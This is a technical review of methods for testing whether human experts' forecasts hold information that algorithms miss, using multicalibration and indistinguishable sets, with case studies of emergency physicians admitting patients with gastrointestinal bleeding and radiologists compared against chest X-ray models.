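E[R²] − η = E[R²] − 2E[(g − h)R] + E[(g − h)²]

which rearranges to

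E[(g − h)R] = (η + E[(g − h)²]) / 2

The right-hand side is at least η/2. If g and h are both probabilities, their difference lies between −1 and 1, so g − h is a function c with an average product of at least η/2. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* gives the special case in which h is 1/2 for everyone, where beating h in squared error is essentially the same as weak learning.

For the informed expert in the first section, h(X) = X. Let c be +1 when the expert's forecast is above sign(X) and −1 when it is below. Then δ is about 0.34, and adding 0.34c to the algorithm's forecast cuts the error from 1.33 to 1.22. The best linear correction gave 1.21.

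A function c can also handle cases in which the meaning of the human's forecast depends on the record. ExpertTest with squared error misses the earlier example, in which Y = XU and Ŷ = U. There, c = XŶ has δ = 1 if U is always +1 or −1, and adding c to the algorithm's forecast of zero removes all the error.

The three kinds of audit give the learner different things to predict:

| Audit | What the learner predicts | From what | Use of a successful rule |
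|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | The algorithm's decisions | Protected attributes | Identifies a group treated differently |
| Multicalibration | The forecast's errors | Features that define the groups | Corrects the forecast |
| Hidden information | The errors of h | The record and the human's forecast | Corrects h |

The derivation for hidden information therefore resembles multicalibration more than the fairness theorem that Alur and colleagues cite. In a fairness audit, a successful rule predicts the algorithm's decision, which doesn't by itself help forecast the outcome.

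### Searching for c

The derivation requires the function c itself, which ExpertTest does not supply. The auditors in the fairness and multicalibration theorems, unlike ExpertTest, must return a group or a witness.

An auditor can easily turn a search into a test by searching for c in half of the cases, then checking in the other half whether the average product of c and R is clearly above zero. Using separate cases matters because a search through many functions will usually find one that fits the first half by luck.

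The search can be as hard as any agnostic learning problem, even when h is the best possible forecast from X. Suppose the human's forecast Ŷ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the record X says, and the outcome is Y = ZŶ, where Z is +1 for patients the human is right about and −1 for the others. Z depends on X in some unknown way. The record alone doesn't help predict Y, so the best h is zero. To use the human's forecast, a builder has to predict Z from X. The builder can compute Z = YŶ for past cases, so this is an ordinary learning problem with Z as the label.

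Gopalan and colleagues cite a proof by Daniely that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time method can always solve this problem for halfspaces, even when one halfspace predicts the labels almost perfectly. So an equivalence between detecting and building doesn't make either task easy. Both are much easier when the human's forecast points in the same direction for everyone, because the builder then has few functions to try.

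Each conversion also involves some loss. An average product of 0.1 guarantees a reduction in squared error of only 0.01, and by the converse, that reduction guarantees an average product of only 0.005. Losses of this size are normal in learning theory, where an equivalence usually means that each quantity is at least some polynomial in the other, but they could make the effect undetectable with a few hundred patients.

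### Faults in the algorithm's forecast

If a function c correlates with R, then h can be improved. But, as with the encompassing regression, the reason may be only that h makes poor use of the record.

These are the figures for the earlier simulations, including the badly fitted algorithm that forecasts X/2:

| Algorithm's forecast | Expert | Function c | δ | Error before | Error after adding δc |
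|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Informed | Sign of Ŷ − sign(X) | 0.34 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| X/2 | Uninformed | Sign of Ŷ | 0.34 | 1.67 | 1.55 |
| X/2 | None | Sign of X | 0.50 | 1.67 | 1.42 |

An informed expert paired with a good algorithm gives the same δ as an uninformed expert paired with a poor one. A builder gains equally from both, at least until someone fixes the poor algorithm. An auditor who reports hidden information in both cases is wrong about the uninformed expert. The last row shows that the poor algorithm could have gained more from the record alone.

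The ambiguity disappears if h is the best possible forecast from X. R then averages zero for every record. If the human has no hidden information, R is also unrelated to Ŷ among cases with the same record, so the product of R and any function c averages zero. A nonzero average would reveal hidden information. In practice, though, the best possible forecast is unknown.

An auditor who knew how the human's forecasts were distributed for each record would not need a perfect h. The auditor could subtract from c its average for each record, and the result would be uncorrelated with anything computed from X, including the errors in h. In the second row of the table, this would reduce δ from 0.34 to zero. The generalised covariance measure uses this approach, with Ŷ itself as c, but it has to estimate the human's average forecast from data.

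In their 2024 paper, Alur and colleagues instead compare h with a chosen class of models. They look for information in the human's forecasts only among cases that no model in the class can distinguish.

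## Sets of cases that no available model can tell apart

Patients with identical records are rare. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* sorts 2,893 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding by the nine items in the Glasgow-Blatchford score and gets 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Sorting by the total score gives at most 24 groups, but the test then compares the physicians only with that score. In their 2024 paper, Alur and colleagues define groups between these extremes. Patients in such a group can have different records, but no model in a chosen class can usefully tell them apart.

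### Indistinguishable sets

F is the chosen class of models, and each model f in F turns a record into a forecast between 0 and 1. F could be a handful of existing algorithms, every decision tree that reaches a forecast after at most three questions about a patient, or everything that a certain type of neural network can compute. Alur and colleagues leave the choice to the user, who should include the models that one could realistically build for the task.

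A set of records S is α-indistinguishable if, for every f in F,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

The available models cannot tell the cases in a set S apart if, within S, no model's forecasts rise or fall with the outcome by more than a small amount. A multicalibrated partition divides all the cases into sets that each meet this condition. The definition is a version of multicalibration, which *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) restated in terms of covariance.

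Suppose that two drugs are each dangerous alone but safe together. A quarter of patients take both, a quarter take neither, a quarter take only the first, and a quarter take only the second. Suppose also that F contains only linear models, which add a fixed amount to the forecast for each drug. Half of the patients on the first drug are in danger, and so are half of those not on it. The same is true of the second drug, so the forecasts of every linear model have zero covariance with danger, and all the patients form one indistinguishable set. If F also contains decision trees with two questions, one of those trees identifies every patient in danger, so we have to divide the set.

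Patients in an indistinguishable set can differ greatly in risk, as long as no model in F detects the difference. Knowing a patient's set can also be very informative, because average risk can vary from set to set.

How strict a given α is depends on how common the outcome is. Covariance between two quantities that lie between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1/4, so 0.01 is usually small. But if only 1% of the patients in a set come to harm, even a perfect forecast has a covariance of 0.0099 with the outcome, so at α = 0.01 the set counts as indistinguishable whatever F contains.

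### Learning the sets by boosting

When F is a short list of models, we can group cases so that each model gives nearly the same forecast for every case in a group. If no model's forecasts vary by more than 4α within a group, the group is α-indistinguishable, because a forecast that hardly varies can't covary much with the outcome. For α = 0.01, the limit is 4 percentage points.

This doesn't work for a class with infinitely many models, such as all small decision trees. Alur and colleagues instead use a boosting algorithm, which builds an accurate predictor by fitting many weak models in turn. The algorithm, LSBoost, comes from Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*:

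1. Start with any predictor h and round its forecasts to a fixed grid, such as whole percentages.
2. For each forecast value, take the cases that have it and find the model in F with the lowest squared error on those cases.
3. Replace the old forecasts with those of the new models and round again.
4. Repeat until a round lowers the overall squared error by less than a chosen amount.

Each set contains the cases that share a final forecast. Squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so if the chosen amount is 0.001, the algorithm stops within about 1,000 rounds.

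We can see how it works by changing the drug example so that 40% of patients take neither drug and 20% are in each of the other three groups. Overall, 40% of patients are in danger, so we start with a forecast of 40% for everyone. The best linear model then gives about 29% to patients on neither drug, 43% to patients on one and 57% to patients on both. The squared error falls only from 0.240 to 0.229, but the patients now have three different forecasts. In the next round, the algorithm fits a separate model to each of these three groups and forecasts 0%, 100% and 0%. The error is now zero, although no single linear model can get it below 0.229.

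In the original example, with four equally common combinations, the algorithm stops at once because no linear model improves on a forecast of 50%. Globus-Harris and colleagues proved exactly when this kind of failure can occur. Multicalibration over F guarantees the best possible forecast from X if and only if F meets a "weak learning" condition. Wherever the best possible forecast beats a constant on some set of records, at least one model in F must beat a constant there too. (The theorem assumes that F includes every rescaled version, a + bf, of the models in it, as the class of linear models does.)

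Alur and colleagues connect the algorithm's progress to their definition of indistinguishability. Under the same assumption about rescaling, every set is 2α-indistinguishable if no model in F can lower the squared error in any set by as much as α².

### Regression on the human's forecast

Once we have the sets, we use past cases to regress the outcome on the human's forecast within each set. For a new patient, we find the set that the record belongs to and put the human's forecast into that set's regression formula. We use the models in F only to help define the sets.

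The first theorem compares this regression with every model in F. All errors are mean squared errors within one set:

error of the regression ≤ error of f − 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² + 2α

So the regression's error is lower than that of any model in F by at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. The proof compares both with always forecasting the set's average outcome, which has an error equal to the variance of Y.

Regressing Y on the human's forecast Ŷ lowers this error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)²/Var(Ŷ), the same c²/v from the discussion of ExpertTest. A forecast between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)².

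For a model f, expanding the square gives

E[(Y − f)²] = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(f, Y) + (E[Y] − E[f])²

The second and fourth terms can't be negative and the covariance is at most α, so the model's error is at least Var(Y) − 2α. Combining the two results gives the theorem. Gopalan and colleagues had already compared set averages with the models in a class, but their squared-error result applied to yes-or-no outcomes and had 4α instead of 2α.

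In a hypothetical set, half the patients come to harm, and the physician says yes to half of all the patients. Harm follows 70% of the time after a yes and 30% of the time after a no. The chance that the physician says yes and harm follows is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. Forecasting the set's average of 50% for everyone gives a squared error of 0.25. The regression forecasts 70% after a yes and 30% after a no, which gives a squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The reduction of 0.04 equals 4 × 0.10². If α is 0.005, the regression's squared error is lower than that of every model in F by at least 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03.

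The reduction here equals the guaranteed minimum because the physician says yes half the time. If the physician said yes to 90% of patients, the variance of the forecasts would be 0.09 instead of 0.25, and with the same covariance the reduction would be almost three times as large.

The regression gives the human's forecast no weight in sets where the covariance is zero, and a negative weight where the covariance is negative. The method therefore uses the human's forecasts only in the sets where they help. Alur and colleagues also extended the theorem to other kinds of human input, such as a physician's written notes. For this extension to hold, a second model must first turn the notes into a forecast that no linear rescaling can noticeably improve.

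### The threshold for detecting and the threshold for gaining

The second theorem turns the same covariance into a test. Suppose that F contains yes-or-no models and that within a set, one of them explains the human's signal. This means that Y ⟂ Ŷ | f(X), so anyone who knows the model's answer learns nothing more about the outcome from the human. The theorem then states that

|Cov(Y, Ŷ)| ≤ √(α/2)

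A larger covariance shows that no single model in F explains the information in the human's forecasts. This test is only for whether one model's output explains that information, whereas Alur and colleagues tested in 2023 whether the whole record does.

The first theorem guarantees a gain when 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² > 2α, or equivalently when |Cov(Y, Ŷ)| > √(α/2). So the same threshold applies to an auditor who wants to be sure that the human adds information and to a builder who wants to be sure of beating every model in F. For α = 0.02, the threshold is 0.10, which is the covariance in the example.

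The exact match depends on the constants in the proofs, though, and we can improve the one for the test. Let p be the share of cases for which f says yes. If f explains the human's signal, outcomes and human forecasts are related only because both differ between the cases where f says yes and those where it says no. Therefore

Cov(Y, Ŷ) = p(1 − p) × (difference in average outcome) × (difference in average human forecast)

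The first two factors multiply to Cov(f, Y), which is at most α in absolute value, and the third is at most 1, so |Cov(Y, Ŷ)| can't exceed α. For α = 0.02, an auditor can therefore detect information at any covariance above 0.02, but the builder's guarantee starts at 0.10. Between 0.02 and 0.10, the regression does better than the set's average, but one of the models in F might do better than the regression.

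The two thresholds match again if we define the sets by error reduction, as boosting does. Suppose that F includes every rescaled version of its models, and that no model in F lowers the squared error in a set by more than η compared with predicting the set's average. Regression on the human's forecast then beats every model by at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − η, which is positive when the covariance is larger than √η/2. If a yes-or-no model in F explained the human's signal, its covariance with the outcome would be at least as large as the human's, by the equation above. Rescaling that model would lower the error by at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)², which therefore couldn't exceed η. Both thresholds are therefore √η/2.

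| What we know about the models in a set | Covariance above which the regression must beat every model | Covariance above which no yes-or-no model explains the human's signal |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance with the outcome at most α, theorems as published | √(α/2) | √(α/2) |
| Covariance with the outcome at most α, improved bound for the test | √(α/2) | α |
| Reduction in squared error at most η | √η/2 | √η/2 |

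### The argument for a tight connection

These results are the most direct answer so far to the 2023 conjecture that detecting hidden information and building better predictors are closely connected. The argument for the connection runs as follows:

1. We can divide the cases into sets in which no model in F does much better than the set's average.
2. If the human's forecasts add something to the models in F, they covary with the outcome in at least one of these sets.
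3. Where they covary, regression on the human's forecast lowers the error.
4. An auditor who finds the covariance therefore has a better predictor as well, and a builder whose regression lowers the error has also detected that the human adds something.

For squared error, the last two steps are sound. Within a set, the regression lowers the error exactly when the covariance is not zero, and the two take about the same amount of work to calculate. Nearly all the work goes into finding the sets, and ExpertTest doesn't need them.

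The first two steps can be disputed, and so can the meaning of the conclusion. Even if the argument holds, it shows only that the human adds something to the models in F, which doesn't prove that the human has hidden information.

### Informative forecasts with no covariance

A forecast can be informative without covarying with the outcome. Suppose a physician rates each patient's risk as 0, 1/2 or 1, and gives each rating to a third of the patients in a set. Harm comes to 60% of the patients rated 0, perhaps because some serious illnesses look mild at first, to 30% of those rated 1/2, and to 60% of those rated 1. The ratings' covariance with harm is zero, so a straight-line regression gives them no weight and forecasts 50% for every patient. Forecasting 60%, 30% and 60% for the three ratings would cut the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.23.

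Alur and colleagues proved a version of the first theorem for curved relationships, but it still measures the gain by the covariance between Ŷ and Y, so it guarantees nothing here. We get a guarantee only if we first convert the ratings into forecasts of 60% and 30%. Their covariance with harm is 0.02, which guarantees a reduction of only 0.0016, although the true reduction is 0.02.

This problem doesn't arise when both the forecast and the outcome are yes-or-no. In that case, zero covariance means that harm is equally common after a yes and after a no, so the forecast is uninformative about the set as a whole. But opposite effects in different parts of the set can still cancel out, as in the earlier example where Y = XU. For example, if every record implies a 50% chance of harm, half the patients are women, and a physician is always right about men and always wrong about women, the covariance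 across all patients is zero.

No algorithm can predict harm from these records, so all the patients together form an indistinguishable set for any F. The men and the women also form indistinguishable sets separately. Both groupings meet the definition with α = 0, but the single set hides all the physician's information, which the split by sex reveals in full. Boosting would leave the patients in a single set, because it separates records that predict different outcomes without using how the human's forecasts relate to those outcomes. Finding the better grouping means predicting from the record whether the physician will be right, which is the hard learning problem described in the previous section.

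*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* acknowledges that multicalibrated partitions are not always unique and offers no guidance on choosing between them. Trying every possible grouping isn't feasible, and some groupings would show a strong covariance by chance.

### Learning the sets from limited data

Gopalan and colleagues showed that a weak agnostic learner for F is enough to compute a multicalibrated partition efficiently. But such a learner may not exist if F is a rich class, and Alur and colleagues list this among the main limitations of their method.

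LSBoost also gives a weaker guarantee than the theorems assume. It stops when the overall error is no longer falling by much, so a model in F may still be able to lower the error in a small set. If the stopping threshold is 0.001, the model could lower the error by up to 0.1 in a set that contains 1% of the cases. One more round of boosting might have found the improvement that a human appears to contribute in such a set. Alur and colleagues suggest reading their results as true of a typical set.

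The number of past cases also limits how finely we can divide them, because smaller sets give less precise estimates. With 100 cases in a set like the one in the example, the estimated covariance has a standard error of about 0.023. An estimate of 0.10 then has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.055 to 0.145, which lies above a threshold of 0.05. With 25 cases, the interval would be twice as wide and would include values close to zero. An auditor who checks many sets must also allow for chance findings. The paper's guarantee for finite samples assumes that the analyst chooses the sets without using the cases to which the regressions are later fitted.

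In practice, nobody can confirm that every model in a large class has a covariance below α, so the theorems may not apply to the sets that boosting produces. An analyst can still use new cases to check whether the human's forecasts lower the error within each set, and this check is valid regardless of how the sets were formed.

### Other measures of error

The guaranteed gain of 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² is specific to squared error, but it builds on a result that covers many other measures of error. Gopalan and colleagues proved that the set averages from a multicalibrated partition, after a simple conversion that depends on the measure, do almost as well as any model in the class or any moderate weighted combination of its models. The measure must be convex, which roughly means that the penalty grows at least in proportion to the size of the error, and it must not change too abruptly.

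They also showed that the result fails for some non-convex measures, and for yes-or-no rules made by applying a cut-off to a model in the class. In the drug example with equally common combinations, the linear models leave all the patients in one set with a forecast of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss as a yes-or-no prediction. But if we count the drugs a patient takes, which is a linear model, and predict danger when the count is at least one, we are right 75% of the time. Anyone comparing a human with rules of this kind has to include the rules in F from the start.

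The theorems also require the outcome to be a single number between 0 and 1. For outcomes with many categories, or for text written by a generative model, researchers are still looking for definitions of calibration that are both meaningful and efficient to check, according to the survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025).

### Information missing from the record and skill in reading it

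A human can beat every model in F without knowing anything the record leaves out. Suppose a pharmacist reads the same records as the linear models in the drug example and notices which patients take exactly one of the two drugs. The pharmacist's forecasts have a covariance of 1/4 with danger, the highest possible, and using them cuts the squared error from 0.25 to zero. This shows that no linear model can replace the pharmacist, but a decision tree with two questions would do just as well using the same records.

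Alur and colleagues state that an expert in their framework may have information that X lacks, use a rule that F lacks, or both, and that the covariance does not show which. One of their experiments is clearly about skill, because the radiologists saw only the X-ray image, which the algorithms also had.

A short calculation shows what it would take to separate the two. Let g(X) be the human's average forecast for each record. If the human has no hidden information, then within any set

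Cov(Y, Ŷ) = Cov(Y, g(X))

because whatever else affects the human's forecast is unrelated to the outcome. If g is in F, the right-hand side is at most α in size. A covariance above α therefore means either that the human has hidden information or that g is not in F. To conclude that it is hidden information, an auditor has to be confident that F contains the rule by which the human reads the record.

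Alur and colleagues suggest that one could justify this by letting F contain every rule that a person could plausibly carry out, such as all functions that a circuit of limited size can compute. Anything the human adds to such a class must come from outside the record. But learning the indistinguishable sets of a class this broad is usually infeasible, because weak agnostic learning is hard even for halfspaces.

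A more practical approach is to make F richer in stages and check whether the human's contribution remains. If it disappears when we replace linear models with decision trees, it probably came from skill in reading the record. If it persists through several richer classes, hidden information becomes more likely, although the next class might still account for it. The limit of this process, which takes more data to approach at each step, is a partition based on the best possible forecast from X. Every record in a set then has the same true risk, so g(X) can't covary with the outcome within the set, and any covariance between the human's forecast and the outcome must come from hidden information.

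The distinction matters to a hospital deciding whether to invest in a better algorithm or in physicians' time, because a better algorithm might reproduce a skill but not information that nobody recorded. It may not matter to someone building a tool today.

The choice of F also matters in audits of algorithms. Suppose a lender's algorithm uses only its nine declared variables but combines them in a complicated way. An auditor who takes F to be the linear models may find a large covariance between the algorithm's estimates and defaults within the sets, and could wrongly conclude that the lender uses undeclared data. The auditor can avoid this mistake by using exact matches on the nine variables, or by including models in F that are at least as flexible as the lender's own.

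## Results with emergency physicians, radiologists and untrained judges

Researchers have applied these tests to emergency physicians deciding whom to admit, radiologists reading chest X-rays, and members of the public guessing from photographs which team had won a game. In each case, the human forecasts contained information that the algorithms in the comparison had missed. It is far less clear how much that information improved the predictions.

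### Patients with gastrointestinal bleeding

In 2023, Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals in one academic health system between 2014 and 2018. X was the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rounded as the score requires, and Ŷ was the physician's decision to admit or discharge. Y was whether the patient had an adverse outcome, defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital with bleeding within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had an adverse outcome.

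They compared the physicians with simple rules that admit everyone whose score is above a threshold:

| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome whom the rule admits | Other patients whom the rule sends home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
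| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule was right for 79% of patients and the physicians for 55%. But this comparison gives an unnecessary admission the same weight as sending home someone in danger. The most accurate rule would have sent home about 400 patients who had adverse outcomes, whereas the physicians sent home about 15. The rule that admits everyone scoring above 0 is a fairer comparison, because it and the physicians both admitted 99% of the patients who had adverse outcomes. Among the other patients, the physicians sent home 24% and the rule 19%, so the physicians did slightly better on this measure.

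The result of ExpertTest depends on the relevant pairs, whose two patients differ in both decision and outcome:

| Pairs in the test | Relevant pairs | Relevant pairs in which the physicians admitted the right patient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

All pairs were exact matches except for 265 of the 1,808 in the last row. Relevant pairs are rare because the physicians admitted most patients.

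Alur and colleagues repeated the test with two other choices of X. In the first, they matched patients only on the total score, and the physicians were right in 71 of the 76 relevant pairs. In the second, they used the exact readings for the four measured inputs, such as haemoglobin and blood pressure. No two patients then matched exactly, but the closest 1,000 pairs were very similar, and the physicians were right in 36 of the 42 relevant pairs. So the physicians' advantage probably doesn't come mainly from seeing exact readings that the score rounds off.

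The physicians' extra information may still be in the hospital's files. A patient's medication list, for example, could show that the patient takes blood thinners. The test shows that no algorithm using only the nine inputs can match the physicians, but one with access to the full medical record might.

### Outcomes that depend on admission

Admission can affect the outcome, since patients normally have urgent procedures in hospital. Alur and colleagues argue that two features of their data greatly reduce this problem. The emergency physician decides whether to admit the patient, but a gastrointestinal specialist usually decides whether to operate, so the physician doesn't simply make the forecast come true. If the physician wrongly sends a patient home, a return visit within 30 days counts as an adverse outcome.

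Some bias remains. A patient may go home with bleeding that a specialist would have treated, and recover anyway. This counts as a correct discharge, although admitting the same patient would also have counted as correct. The data also omit return visits to hospitals outside the system, which makes some discharges look better than they were. Hospital care may create the opposite bias by preventing a death, which makes a necessary admission look unnecessary.

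Based on the published percentages, about 15 of the roughly 500 patients sent home had a recorded adverse outcome, compared with nearly half of those admitted. A few dozen unrecorded adverse outcomes among the discharged patients could therefore weaken the result considerably.

### The size of the possible gain

The p-values are strong evidence that the physicians' decisions add information, but they don't measure how much the decisions could improve a forecast. The earlier formula for the reduction in squared error, c²/v, gives a rough estimate. Here c is the covariance of decision and outcome, and v is the variance of the decisions, both among patients with the same record.

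For each pair, multiply the difference in outcomes by the difference in decisions. The average of this product is twice the covariance. Among all 1,808 pairs, 66 favour the physicians and 4 go against them, so

c ≈ ½ × (66 − 4) / 1,808 ≈ 0.017

The variance v can't exceed 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.12, the variance of the decisions across all patients, so adding the physician's decision to the best forecast from the nine inputs should lower the mean squared error by at least 0.017²/0.12, or about 0.002. The gain could be larger, because v may be well below 0.12 and the best weight on the decision may differ between kinds of patient. But a p-value below 0.001 is compatible with a very small improvement.

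### The same patients in seven sets

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) measured the improvement directly, using 2,893 of the patients to build forecasts and the other 724 to test them. Its model class F contained every regression tree that reaches its forecast in at most three splits on the nine inputs and the total score. The boosting algorithm LSBoost divided the patients into seven sets that these trees could not usefully divide further.

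Within these sets, the physicians' decisions still correlated with the outcomes of the 724 test patients, most clearly in the fourth set. In the highest-risk set, where the algorithm predicted at least a 90% chance of an adverse outcome, the physicians admitted everyone, so their decisions gave no way to tell these patients apart.

A forecast that gave every patient the average risk of their set had a mean squared error of 0.1442 (95% confidence interval 0.1278 to 0.1609). Regression on the physician's decision within each set lowered the error to 0.1362 (0.1211 to 0.1541). Because the intervals overlap heavily, the paper concludes that the physicians' judgement does not improve the mean squared error.

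That conclusion is too strong, because the two separate intervals don't show how uncertain the 0.008 difference in error is. Both forecasts are for the same 724 patients, and a patient who is hard to predict raises the error of both, so much of the chance variation cancels when we subtract one error from the other. If both forecasts are well calibrated and the physician's decision never moves a forecast by more than 60 percentage points, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.004. At that upper limit, the improvement is twice its standard error and borderline significant, but the actual standard error may be smaller. The result is therefore consistent with a real reduction in error of about 5%, though only a paired test on the original data could confirm it.

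### Automating most admissions

The same paper also looked at decisions. In each of the seven sets, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the physician, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. The table shows two that the paper highlights, next to the physicians and a simple score rule:

| Policy | Decisions automated | Patients with an adverse outcome whom the policy admits | Other patients whom the policy admits |
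|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide everything | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Admit everyone in the highest-risk set, physicians decide the rest | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Physicians decide only in the fourth set | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |
| Admit everyone with a score above 2 (all 3,617 patients) | 100% | 97% | 57% |

Automatically admitting patients in the highest-risk set would change nothing in these data, because the physicians already admitted all of them. The paper suggests that such a rule could still improve safety by ensuring that these patients always get immediate care.

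The policy that automates 86% of decisions has a larger effect. Among the 724 test patients, it would have avoided roughly 100 unnecessary admissions, but it would also have sent home about eight patients who had adverse outcomes, whereas the physicians sent home one. The consensus in US and international guidelines is that an algorithmic rule should identify at least 99% of patients who will have adverse outcomes. This policy identifies 97.4%, and the paper warns that it may be unsuitable for real use.

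The score rule, which admits everyone with a score above 2, gives nearly the same rates without using the physician at all. Its figures come from the full group of patients, so the match is only approximate, but a gap of three or four percentage points in unnecessary admissions could be due to chance in a test group of this size. The paper also used the 724 test patients to choose the best of the 2,187 policies, which tends to make the chosen ones look better than they would on new patients. Most of the reduction in unnecessary admissions therefore seems to come from accepting more risk, with little from the physicians' extra information.

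### Radiologists and eight X-ray models

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues compared radiologists with eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. Developers had trained the models on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The test set had 500 other X-rays, which eight radiologists had labelled for several conditions. The study treated the majority view of five radiologists as the truth and used the other three as the human forecasters.

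The main analysis concerned atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. Across all 500 images, the three radiologists and the eight models did about equally well. The researchers then grouped the images by the models' yes-or-no answers. One group contained the 148 images (29.6%) that all eight models had classified as showing atelectasis.

Since the models give the same answer for all 148 images, they can't distinguish the true cases from the false alarms. The radiologists could, to some extent. The percentages in the paper imply that 106 of the images were true cases and 42 were not, which gives these counts:

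| Forecaster | True cases identified, out of 106 | False alarms identified, out of 42 | Correct answers, out of 148 | Squared error after regression on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 | 0.203 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 | 0.187 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 | 0.196 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 | 0.196 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every model on these images, which is true by their chosen measure, the correlation between answers and truth. That correlation is at best zero for a forecaster who always gives the same answer. By number of correct answers, however, two radiologists beat the models by one image and the third did clearly worse. Radiologist 1 caught 18 false alarms but missed 17 true cases.

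The radiologists' answers are more useful as an input to a forecast than as a replacement for the models. When radiologist 1 answered yes, 89 of 113 images (79%) were true cases, compared with 17 of 35 (49%) when the answer was no. Forecasting with these two percentages instead of the overall 72% lowers the squared error from 0.203 to 0.187. The other two radiologists' answers give smaller reductions. These calculations fit and test the forecast on the same images, so they somewhat overstate the gain on new ones.

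The grouping uses only the models' yes-or-no answers. If a model reaches its answer by applying a cut-off to a score, using the scores themselves might achieve part of the same gain. Some of the 148 images may score far above the cut-off and others only just above it, and that difference might help identify the false alarms.

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so what they added was not hidden information. They may have been better at interpreting certain images, or radiologists may share labelling habits. The truth here is the opinion of five other radiologists, which one radiologist may predict well even when all six are wrong about the lung. A later scan or the course of the illness would give a more independent measure of the truth.

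The researchers found a similar pattern for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For both, at least two of the three radiologists did better than the models on a sizeable minority of patients. The results for an enlarged heart and for fluid within the lungs looked similar, but the researchers had too little data to be confident.

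### Radiologists and newer systems

The eight models are at least five years old. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reported that the US regulator had cleared one of the first chest X-ray products derived from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Newer systems may recognise some of the false alarms that all eight models missed.

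*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) is the later study closest to the 2024 experiment. It used five models fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of hospital X-rays, and the radiologists' written reports on the same images. It measured how much a forecast, scored by squared error, could improve if a decision-maker used all the available information well. Each model added information to the radiologists' reports, and vice versa. A Vision Transformer added slightly more than the other four models.

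Radiologists writing reports in routine care can often consult a patient's history and earlier scans, so their reports may reflect hidden information as well as skill. The result also may not carry over to the strongest systems now in use, because the five models include Inception v3, a design from 2015.

*Following the Diagnostic Trace* (2026) studied a narrower kind of human input, the places where radiologists direct their attention on an X-ray. A system that generated its own attention maps was 88.40% accurate on one dataset and 92.41% on another. Adding the radiologists' attention raised these figures to 88.80% and 92.64%. The larger gain, 0.4 percentage points, is only four more correct answers per 1,000 images, though the paper describes the relationship as complementary. Attention is also a small part of what a radiologist knows, so these results are little evidence about the value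 of a full diagnosis.

General-purpose models that accept both images and text can still do worse than people. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three human readers individually scored from 59% to 81%, and their majority answer was right on 76% of 80 questions. Of three openly available models, the best, Gemma-4-26B, was right on 69% of 71 questions, and Qwen3-VL-32B was right on 45% of 80. These scores compare accuracy, but they don't show whether the readers' answers would improve a model's forecasts or how readers would do against specialised medical software.

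There is also recent evidence that AI adds to what radiologists find. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a multinational study in which AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine chest X-rays identified 209 previously undiagnosed lung cancers, about one for every 2,400 X-rays. This is compatible with the MIMIC-CXR result, in which the radiologists' and the algorithm's assessments each contained information missing from the other.

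Studying clinical use is more realistic, but it makes it harder to establish who was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists for five years as they worked with an AI system that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists and the system disagreed in predictable ways, which varied between radiologists. When a radiologist had rejected a flag, none of the follow-up scans showed the same disagreement. A clot can form or dissolve between scans, so the follow-up scans don't establish whether the radiologist or the system was right at first.

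The same paper cites an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, in which 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays and gave the AI's output too little weight. Radiologists may therefore not benefit from a system even if its information complements theirs. What the system shows can also change a radiologist's opinion. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "impressionability" and points out that many theoretical models ignore it. A test on unaided readings, like the one with the eight models, may give a poor estimate of what the same radiologists would add after seeing the AI's answer.

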